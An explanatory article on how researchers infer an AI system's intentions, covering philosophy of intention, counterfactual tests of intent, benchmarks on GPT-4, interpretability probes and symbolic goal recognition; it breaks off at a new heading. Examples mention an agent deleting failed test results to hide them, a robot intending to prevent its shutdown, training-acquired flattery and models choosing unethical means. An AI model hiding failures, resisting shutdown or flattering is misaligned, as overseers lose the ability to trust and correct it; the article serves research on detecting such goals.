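# Inferring the intentions of AI systems from symbolic models, internal representations and mechanisms

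## What does it mean to say that a neural network intends something?

Inferring an AI system's intentions means using evidence about its behaviour, its internal workings or both to work out what outcome it is trying to bring about. This is usually easy with conventional software, because a programmer has written the program's purpose into its instructions. Most current AI systems, however, are neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general structure, and a training procedure then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well. The finished network contains no line of code that specifies a goal, so investigators have to find out whether it pursues one.

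The answer matters because the same action can have different causes. Suppose that an AI agent maintaining a company's software deletes a file of failed test results. It may have mistaken the file for a leftover, in which case clearer instructions will solve the problem. If it deleted the file to hide the failures, clearer instructions will not help, and the company has reason to check everything else the agent has done. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) points out that deception, manipulation, harm, responsibility and blame all depend on the notion of intention, yet machine-learning researchers often avoid the word. One group it cites defined lying for language models without mentioning intent to deceive, arguing that intention had no clear definition for such models. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*,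 gives an example from lending, in which a system may believe that lenders often refuse people from a certain group, or may have the goal of getting them refused.

### How a network computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a score for every possible next token. It computes these scores in successive stages called layers. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input.

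Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which the layers communicate through a residual stream. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's list to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token's list at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the update as two additions, where x is the list as it enters the layer:

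x′ = x + attention(x)

next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

A made-up one-layer network illustrates the arithmetic. It takes a two-word restaurant review and predicts whether the next word will be "recommended" or "avoid". Its residual stream holds only two numbers per word, the first for negation and the second for praise. The word "not" enters as (1, 0), "good" as (0, 1) and "very" as (0, 0).

- For the review "not good", attention takes the first number of "not" and adds it to the list for "good", which becomes (1, 1). The MLP has a single unit, which adds the two numbers, subtracts 1, and passes on the result if it is above zero. Here it passes on 1. The MLP multiplies this by −2 and adds it to the second number, so the list becomes (1, −1).
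- For "very good", attention adds nothing, the unit passes on 0, and the list stays at (0, 1).

The output stage uses the second number as the score for "recommended" and its opposite as the score for "avoid". The network therefore predicts "avoid" after "not good" and "recommended" after "very good". The multipliers are weights, and they are the same for both reviews. The lists and the unit's output are activations, which differ between the reviews.

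Real networks are much harder to read. Chalmers estimates that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, has over 10,000 numbers per token, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that real layers include normalisation and other operations the simple formula leaves out. The additive structure still helps researchers a great deal. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the stream at any layer equals the original input plus everything the components have written to it so far, so researchers can break the computation down into separate contributions.

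### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only scores possible next tokens. To generate a passage of text, a program picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. An agent needs additional software that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so the agent carries information from one step to the next only in the accumulated text, including any notes it has saved, and in the activations the model computes from that text.

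Developers usually train a model in at least two stages. It first learns to predict large amounts of existing text, and later goes through reinforcement learning, which makes answers and actions that earn a high score more likely. The first stage makes intentions harder to identify. A model given half a detective novel may compute that the butler will poison the soup, which is a prediction about a story. When the same model, now working as an agent, computes that its next message will request a refund, its internal state could be a similar prediction about text or something closer to a commitment. Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether the attitudes of a pure language model concern mainly words or also the world, although he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

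### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers describe belief, desire and intention as propositional attitudes, meaning stances towards a statement about the world, such as "the server is down". An engineer who believes that the server is down will restart it. A saboteur who wants it to be down may unplug it. Someone else may merely suppose that it is down to work out what would follow.

Chalmers argues that interpreting an AI system requires identifying both the statement it represents and the stance it takes toward that statement. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, they still do not know whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. Even with the whole statement, they would still need to find out whether the network treats it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

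Whether AI systems have attitudes at all is controversial, partly because many people reserve words such as "belief" for things with minds. Chalmers avoids this problem by defining less demanding versions of these attitudes. In his example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. A goal in this sense is an outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour, and it does not require a mind.

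The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. A person can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the further intention of writing an introduction, and press a key intentionally. Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) recommends starting with plans for the future, because these show most clearly how intentions differ from desires. Bratman might want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both. His reasoning would be faulty only if he intended to do both. Even a person's strongest desire is not yet an intention, because they can have it without having committed to act on it.

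### What intentions do

Bratman defines intention by its role in planning. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) writes that plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, and filter the possible solutions to those problems. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) give the example of an agent who has decided to attend a meeting. She no longer weighs up whether to go, and she can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She thinks about how to get there on time and stops considering anything that would make her miss it.

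Plans of this kind are usually incomplete. A person may decide to buy a book without deciding whether to pay by card or in cash. Planning to spend all her cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with her plan to buy the book.

On this account, agents need intentions because thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime. An agent that recalculated the best course of action at every moment would fall behind events, and a plan spares it most of that calculation. The agent therefore must not reconsider its plan too readily. It must still do so when something important comes up, so Bratman and colleagues add a mechanism that lets certain options through the filter even though they are incompatible with the plan.

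Bratman's account suggests that an agent that intends an outcome should keep to it without constantly reconsidering, try a different route when one is blocked, and reject options that would defeat the plan. A thermostat has a goal in the modest sense, but it does none of these things. An AI agent might do all three, and an investigator can check for each without deciding whether the system is conscious.

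The checks can mislead, as one of Bratman's own examples shows. In *Two Faces of Intention*, a player tries two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. He knows the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but playing both is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. Yet Bratman denies that he intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the second target as well, and he knew he could not hit both. An AI agent that starts two incompatible repairs to a program, hoping that one will work, is in the same position. A test based only on whether the agent filters out incompatible plans would find no intention behind either repair, although the agent is clearly aiming at something with each.

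According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's theory needs too many different states that all resemble intention. One alternative keeps the ordinary view that the player intends to hit each target, and treats consistency as a demand that other considerations can outweigh. Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe disagree more deeply. They deny that intending is a mental state and hold that a person who intends to do something is already, in a sense, in the course of doing it. On their view, it would be a mistake to search for a separate inner item called the intention. This view has some trouble explaining intentions that need no preparation, such as the intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow.

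### Software with explicit intentions

AI researchers turned Bratman's theory into a type of program, the belief-desire-intention architecture. The 1988 paper sketched one, with separate stores for the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a version that runs as a loop. In each cycle, the program lists the options that recent events have raised, selects some, adds them to its intentions and carries out any action that is due. It then takes in new events and deletes intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

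Their main application was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. One agent handled each arriving aircraft, and a sequencing agent worked out the landing order. The sequencing agent kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed, or until its stored beliefs implied that the next aircraft could not arrive at its assigned time. Classical decision theory would have required a new calculation whenever the wind changed, but OASIS kept the same order as long as the aircraft could still meet their times.

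In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, an intention is a data structure. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* describes the usual design, in which an intention is a stack of plans for a hierarchy of subgoals. An engineer can print the stack to see what the agent intends.

A trained network has no part labelled "intention" where an investigator can look its intentions up, but this does not show that it has none. Rao and Georgeff say that designers can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving each its own data structure. They chose separate structures because these make a system easier to build, verify and communicate with. Ward and colleagues add that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion and combine poorly with statistical learning, so they propose a formal test for intended outcomes instead.

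### Standing states and active ones

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. The belief is a standing state, which becomes active when somebody asks about France. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, with standing attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations. In the restaurant example, the weights store the rule that "not" reverses "good". The verdict on a particular review exists only in the activations, while the network processes that review.

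A model can get a goal from its prompt, which is the text it is given, or from its training. When a user asks for the cheapest flight to Oslo, the goal is in the prompt and normally lapses when the conversation ends. A goal acquired in training lasts longer. Suppose people rated a model's answers during training and gave higher marks to flattering ones. The model might then seek approval in every later conversation, although no prompt mentions it. Anyone can read a goal in the prompt, but a goal acquired in training need not be written down anywhere.

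The division is not strict. A goal in the prompt affects the model only because training has produced weights that make it follow instructions, and a goal stored in the weights must shape activations before it can influence an action. Researchers who record activations only during harmless tasks may therefore miss a goal that becomes active in rare circumstances.

### What would make the attribution true?

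Suppose an investigator reports that an agent intends to finish its task before a deadline. Philosophers disagree about what would make this report true, and therefore about what would count as evidence for it.

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and wants if we can reliably predict its behaviour over a wide range of situations by treating it as a rational agent. In this method, which he named the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett does not require each belief or want to match a particular part of the system's machinery. The evidence is the system's behaviour, especially in situations that were not used to form the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that an agent intends to meet a deadline gains support if the agent drops optional checks when the deadline is moved earlier,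 or asks for help when one part of the work falls behind. Measurements from inside the network are useful to the extent that they improve the predictions.

On the representationalist view, which Jerry Fodor defended, the agent must contain a state with the relevant content, in this case that the task is finished before the deadline, and this state must cause the action. Successful predictions may suggest that such a state exists, but if it does not, the attribution of intention is false.

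Chalmers identifies two principles that philosophers use to decide what content a state carries, and each corresponds to a kind of experiment. The principle of information concerns what the state correlates with, so researchers can check, for example, whether it becomes active whenever the agent has a deadline to meet, however the instructions express it. The principle of use concerns the state's effects, which researchers can test by weakening the state and seeing whether the agent stops hurrying while its other abilities remain intact. Few philosophers think either principle is sufficient alone. The principle of information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy than for perception, and the principle of use often leaves several interpretations open.

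An intention can cause the intended movement without the person moving intentionally, which complicates the causal requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to signal an accomplice by shaking. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. An experiment that shows that a state causes an action therefore still has to show that it does so through the right kind of causal path.

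Whether goals are real inner states is disputed, but networks offer unusually good access to the evidence. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes and desires. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers with access to a network can record its every weight and activation and rerun it under altered conditions. They still lack a reliable rule for inferring attitudes from these numbers. Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes, as a long-term aim. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the work to take decades.

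Current research uses three kinds of method. Neurosymbolic methods explain a system's behaviour or computation with explicit goals, rules and programs. For example, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) infers which gem a simulated agent is trying to get by comparing its moves with the partial plans that a model planner would form. Analysis of internal representations examines what a network's activations encode, such as information about a future action. Mechanistic interpretability traces the computation that leads to an action and alters parts of it to see whether the action changes.

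## How can an intended outcome be told apart from a side effect?

Any method for finding an AI system's intentions has to separate what the system was aiming at from everything else its actions caused. Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut under a bedroom window, delivers its parcel on time and wakes a neighbour. The short cut caused both outcomes, so a log of the robot's movements cannot show which of them the robot was aiming at.

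Ward and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent intended an outcome, based on what the agent would have done if that outcome had been certain anyway. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were sure to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth is her reason for watering them. The test covers the intention with which an agent acts, but not intentions for the future, which Bratman took as his starting point.

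### The definition

Ward and colleagues describe a choice with a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The robot's model has one node for the decision (which route to take), two for its effects (the arrival time and the neighbour's sleep) and one for utility (how much the robot values the result). Every node except the decision has a rule that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it. Conditions outside the robot's control, such as traffic, have probabilities, and a setting is one complete combination of these conditions. To guarantee an outcome, the analyst replaces that node's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

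In its simplest form, the definition compares the agent's action, a, with an alternative, a′. The agent intended to cause a particular outcome by doing a if a′ would have been at least as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under a′.

In a made-up example, being on time is worth 10 to the robot and the neighbour's sleep is worth 0. Route A gets the robot there on time, but it uses fuel worth 1 and wakes the neighbour. Route B uses no fuel but gets the robot there late.

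| Situation | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 9 | 0 | A |
| Punctuality guaranteed | 9 | 10 | B |
| Waking guaranteed | 9 | 0 | A |

If the robot were sure to be on time by either route, it would take route B to save fuel, so it intended to be on time. If the neighbour were sure to be woken either way, it would still take route A, so it did not intend to wake anyone. These conclusions would be the same if the penalty of 1 were for disturbing the neighbour instead of for using fuel, although route B would then score −1 in the last row.

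Agents often act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating yields 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping the money would yield only 4 and she would still donate, but with two guaranteed it would yield 8. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make keeping the money at least as good as donating. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive, belongs to none, because guaranteeing it never helps change her mind.

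They apply the same rule to settings. Suppose that the roads are clear on half of all days, that route B is punctual on those days, and that the robot must choose before it knows the traffic. Route B then yields 5 on average. If punctuality were guaranteed only on congested days, route B would yield 10, which is more than 9. The robot therefore intentionally causes punctual delivery on congested days, but not on clear days, when the parcel would have been on time regardless.

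The full definition replaces single actions with policies, which are rules for choosing an action from what the agent observes. An agent following policy π intended a set of outcomes if some available alternative π* satisfies

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π*, with outcomes Y held in settings W at the values π would give them,

where Y includes the outcomes in question, W includes the setting in question, and no smaller Y or W would do.

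### Means and ends

A robot that fetches coffee has to collect the beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip working towards it. It therefore intends all three by Ward and colleagues' definition, including preventing shutdown. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. They matter for safety because an agent with a harmless final goal can have a harmful instrumental one.

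*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose account Ward and colleagues revised, discusses two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, called "loop", the side track rejoins the main line, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Most people find it less acceptable to divert the trolley in the loop case.

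The guarantee test distinguishes the ordinary side track from the loop. On the side track, the agent would pull the lever even if the man were certain to die anyway, so his death is a side effect. On the loop, a guaranteed collision would save the five without the agent's help, so the agent intended the collision. If only the man's death were guaranteed, say from a heart attack, the trolley would not stop and the agent would still have to pull the lever. By this test, the agent intended the trolley to hit him but did not intend his death, a distinction many people will find too fine. The verdict depends on how the analyst divides events into variables.

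The test handles the earlier case of the AI agent that starts two incompatible repairs better than a search for consistent plans does. If the first repair were sure to succeed without the agent's work, the agent could skip that work. By this test, then, when the first repair succeeds, the agent intended it to.

### Side effects and responsibility

An agent can be responsible for an effect that it did not aim at. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent, which covers aims and the means to them, from oblique intent, which covers almost certain side effects. Ward and colleagues took several of their requirements from this legal study. English courts can convict a person of murder on the basis of oblique intent.

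The standard example is a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, values the payout at 100, the shopping trip he could have taken instead at 1, and the deaths of those on board at some negative amount k. The bombing yields 100 + k. If the payout were guaranteed, he would go shopping instead, for a total of 101, so the deaths are not among his reasons for the bombing. Ashton covers them with a separate definition, under which an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves its aim. The second condition covers cases such as a bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, where the deaths are unlikely overall but nearly certain if the man gets his money.

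This definition does not use the agent's utilities. If an investigator found that the delivery robot had predicted with near certainty that the neighbour would wake, they could call the waking obliquely intended without determining what the robot was aiming at.

Ashton also objects that accounts of direct intent require utilities for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The delivery example has the same problem, since it assigns a value to arriving on time by a route that is always late. A test by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses, avoids this problem by counting an effect as intended if the agent would regard its action as a failure if the effect did not occur. The robot would have failed if the parcel arrived late but not if the neighbour stayed asleep,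 so only the on-time delivery would count as intended. But an investigator using this test needs to know what the agent regards as failure, and a log of its movements does not record that either.

### Intending and causing

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so the rule about smallest sets removes that setting. In every remaining setting, the outcome depended on the decision.

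The revised definition corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. Suppose a recommendation algorithm scores well whenever a user keeps watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The earlier account could imply that the algorithm intended the sleeping user to "watch", because that was the best possible result, even though the algorithm had no influence over it. Under the revised definition, the algorithm intends only the watching that its recommendations cause.

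The correction creates a problem when someone else would have brought about the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. On their theory of causation, Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the breakage, because they hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. But if Suzy knows about Billy and cannot stop him, she does not intentionally break the bottle under Ward and colleagues' definition, because it would break whatever she did. Similarly, if two AI agents each stood ready to carry out the same sabotage, the definition could fail to count it as intentional.

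The diagram alone can rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An agent may still not intend an outcome on such a chain, because its intentions also depend on the rules and probabilities attached to the nodes.

### Tests on trained systems

The definition so far requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome in the real environment and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from its default policy only for a strict gain.

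For example, guaranteeing the delivery robot's punctuality leaves route A's score at 9, because that route was already punctual. If an optimal robot now switches to route B, B must be worth at least 9, which is the condition for having intended punctuality. If B is worth more than 9, an optimal robot must switch. The assumption about strict gains settles ties.

In their first application, Ward and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin and no longer headed for the end, which they take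 as evidence that it did intend to get the coin. They could not check every combination of outcomes, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. In another conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 did not stop at the mention of just any fruit.

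GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A literal reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. This result is harder to interpret than the others because GPT-4's answers fit both of the explanations that Ward and colleagues offer. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Alternatively, it may have made the connection from the start, and the added sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

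The paper reports individual exchanges rather than rates, but *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns its method into a benchmark of 669 questions. A typical question asks what to tell a user who is struggling to save money, and offers two helpful answers, one neutral answer and two unhelpful ones. If the model suggests making a budget, the researchers ask again and add that the user already has one. The model passes if it switches to the other helpful answer or the neutral one. A model choosing at random would do this 16 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on helpfulness and 93 per cent on a similar measure of harmlessness. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 and 19 per cent, but 71 and 87 per cent after the researchers put two worked examples in its prompt. The examples probably showed it how to do the task rather than giving it an intention to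 help, so a low score can reflect confusion about the task as easily as a lack of intention.

A second benchmark, with 915 scenarios, has the same difficulty. It measures how often a model turns to an unethical action, such as spreading rumours about a manager whose job the user wants, when a new fact makes that action necessary for its goal. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 38 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 27 per cent. Random choice would give 25 per cent. The researchers conclude that no model consistently intended unethical means. They suspect that GPT-4 scored lower because it was less willing to act unethically, not because it reasoned less well, but the score does not distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 also wrote the questions for both benchmarks.

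More recently, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applied the definition to the design of algorithms, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This approach may help assign responsibility to developers, but it cannot detect a goal that a network acquired in training without anyone designing it.

### Inconsistent agents and unknown beliefs

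The proof that links behaviour to intention assumes that an agent always makes the best choice, but real systems do not always do so. A robot that picks route A nine times in ten, whatever the circumstances, will make two different choices in 18 per cent of paired trials. An investigator who ran only one pair could mistake such a difference for a response to the guarantee. Repeated trials help, and with a language model the investigator can also compare the scores behind its answers. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a model may score the truthful answer highest and still produce a false one, because the software picks among the options partly at random.

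Some inconsistency is not just random choice, because a model can act against its own beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. Across 3,194 decisions, they compared each move with the best one according to the model's decoded beliefs and the values inferred from its choices. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. Still, an agent that acts against its beliefs may ignore a guarantee that an outcome will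 happen, even when it was aiming at that outcome.

Even a perfectly rational agent's goals can be hard to infer if its beliefs are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make patients well. In training, treatment 1 works for three patients in five and treatment 0 for two in five, and the AI learns this correctly. A new drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at the same level. The paper gives two causal models that fit the training data equally well but predict different results once the drug is used. In the first, treatment 1 works for four patients in five and treatment 0 for one in five. In the second, treatment 1 works for two in five and treatment 0 for four in five. Two AIs with the same goal and training data could therefore choose differently, and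 an observer might mistake their different beliefs for different goals.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues prove a similar limit for discrimination. Under their definition of fairness, an AI that intends to treat two groups alike could produce any pattern of outward decisions.

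Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed may also change what it believes about the user or which character it is playing. A change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), and language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Other systems may have no beliefs about the outcomes of their actions. Model-free reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely without building an explicit model of their consequences, so an agent trained this way may never predict the outcome that its training rewarded.

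### What internal evidence could add

Access to a network's activations allows three further checks on a claim that it intended an outcome:

- **Does the network represent the outcome when it chooses?** Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read the expected arrival time from the robot's activations. They can also check whether the network has registered a guarantee. In the C-4 case, a probe might show whether GPT-4 had recognised the explosive before the user named it, which would help to decide between the two explanations.
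- **Does that representation help to cause the choice?** A network can hold information that it does not use. Researchers can replace the relevant activations with those from another run, a technique called activation patching, and see whether the robot still prefers route A.
- **Does the choice change as the supposed goal predicts when they alter the representation?** Damaging a network may change its behaviour for many reasons, so the direction of the change matters. If the robot intended to be on time, making both routes register as punctual should send it down route B. Making both register as waking the neighbour should leave it on route A.

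The last check repeats the calculations in the table inside the network, by editing its activations. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make such edits in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They train a small module to change a model's activations until the model responds to one prompt as it would to another. They use the edits to suggest which internal locations matter, then test those suggestions by activation patching. They used the method to study how a hint in the prompt affects a model's reasoning even when the model never mentions the hint.

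A network can pass the first check and fail the others. Before gpt-oss-20b began to reason, Okcu and colleagues could decode from its activations, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether it held the key. But the edits they tried on its activations during reasoning gave them little control over its moves. Inserting written reasoning from a different decision did change its moves. The result shows that researchers cannot infer what drives a choice from what they can decode. The edits may have missed the places that mattered, so the model's internal states could still have affected its moves.

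Even a network that passes all three checks may be pursuing a goal that someone else supplied. Shkolnikov compares a model that deceives in an assigned role to a person reading out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. To find out whether a model learned a goal in training, researchers have to repeat the checks with prompts that neither state the goal nor assign a role that implies it.

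## How far can symbolic models infer goals from behaviour?

The guarantee test starts with one suspected outcome, but investigators often have only a record of what an agent did and several goals that could explain it. Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of these goals the agent is pursuing.

One way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour is to use a symbolic model of its world, a set of written rules stating what each action requires and changes. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, uses these rules to find what a sensible agent would do to reach each candidate goal. The investigator then compares these plans with the agent's actions. The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so it applies equally to a person, a robot or a neural network.

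### Goal recognition as planning

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned this idea into a formula. The investigator supplies the rules, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each goal, meaning how likely it seemed before the agent acted. The planner then solves two problems for every goal. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs, Δ, shows how far the agent would have gone out of its way if it had that goal:

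Δ = cost of the cheapest plan with the observed actions − cost of the cheapest plan without them

The next step converts this difference into a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions given the goal:

P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Here β is a rationality parameter. If β is 0, every likelihood is 0.5 and the actions provide no evidence about the goal. The higher β is, the more a detour counts against a goal. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

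In a made-up example, a delivery robot leaves its depot in a city with a square grid of streets, where each block driven carries a penalty of 1. It drives two blocks north. It may be going to a bakery three blocks north and three blocks east of the depot, or to a chemist three blocks due west of the depot. Before seeing the robot move, the investigator considers the two destinations equally likely and sets β to 1.

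| Destination | Cheapest route with the observed moves | Cheapest route without them | Δ | Likelihood | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Chemist | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

Driving north doesn't lengthen the trip for a robot bound for the bakery, because it has to go three blocks north at some point. A robot bound for the chemist would have to drive two blocks north and later two blocks back. The bakery's probability is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.018), or about 0.97.

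This figure depends on the list of candidates. If the investigator adds a library four blocks north and two blocks east, its Δ is also 0. The bakery and the library then get about 0.49 each, although the robot has done nothing new. The investigator can tell them apart only by observing the robot further. If it drives a third and fourth block north, it has overshot the bakery, whose probability falls to 0.19 while the library's rises to 0.81.

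The formula considers only the best plan of each kind, not how many such plans there are. Four of the 20 shortest routes to the bakery begin with two blocks north, as do six of the 15 shortest routes to the library. If the robot chose among the shortest routes at random, the observed moves would be twice as likely on a trip to the library as on a trip to the bakery, but under the formula they are equally likely on both. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation, which works best when good plans are much more likely than poor ones and each goal has a single best plan.

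Tests of the method hid an agent's goal and revealed part of its plan. In one test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions revealed, the true word always ranked first or tied for first, but on average six words shared first place. With half of the actions revealed, about two words did. Each problem took 20 minutes or more to solve because the planner had to find the best plan 40 times. A faster planner that accepted the first plan it found took under a minute, but it never ranked the true word first with a tenth of the actions revealed.

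Goal recognition needs almost no planning if it uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. For example, to put block A on block B, an agent must at some moment be holding A while nothing is on top of B. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) rank goals by the share of their landmarks that the agent has already reached. A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that few other candidate goals share. In their experiments, this approach was much faster than earlier methods and usually at least as accurate.

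All these methods depend on correct rules. Suppose roadworks have closed the street to the west, so that every route to the chemist now begins with two blocks north. An investigator with an old map would still think the chemist a very unlikely destination, even if the robot was going there. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, points out that most goal-recognition methods assume a complete and correct model, which investigators seldom have outside artificial test problems.

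### Agents that plan badly

An agent may also fail to reach its goal because it did not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears. In one run, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, without first collecting the two further keys it needs, so it can no longer reach the gem. No successful plan for the blue gem contains these moves, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula would rule out the blue gem as the goal, even though it best explains the moves.

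Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model the agent as a planner with a randomly chosen search budget. When the budget runs out, the planner follows the most promising partial plan it has found, then searches again. To infer a goal, their program runs many such planners with different goals and budgets, and after each observed move it gives more weight to those whose behaviour matches. A planner with a small budget might well waste its key on the way to the blue gem, so the program can recognise the goal from a failed attempt.

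Eight people watched ten runs, six of which contained mistakes or failures, and inferred the agent's goal. The program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that attributes mistakes to random slips in individual moves. The standard method did badly when the agent turned back to fetch a key, because it treated the return journey as a series of slips and kept giving a high probability to the original goal.

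The program also worked for players who did not plan exactly as it assumed. When five people played the maze game, it ranked their true goal first in 79 per cent of cases after three quarters of their moves. However, they had only three gems to choose from, and the program treated each gem as a final goal, so it could not represent an agent that wanted the gem as a means to something else.

### Adding neural networks

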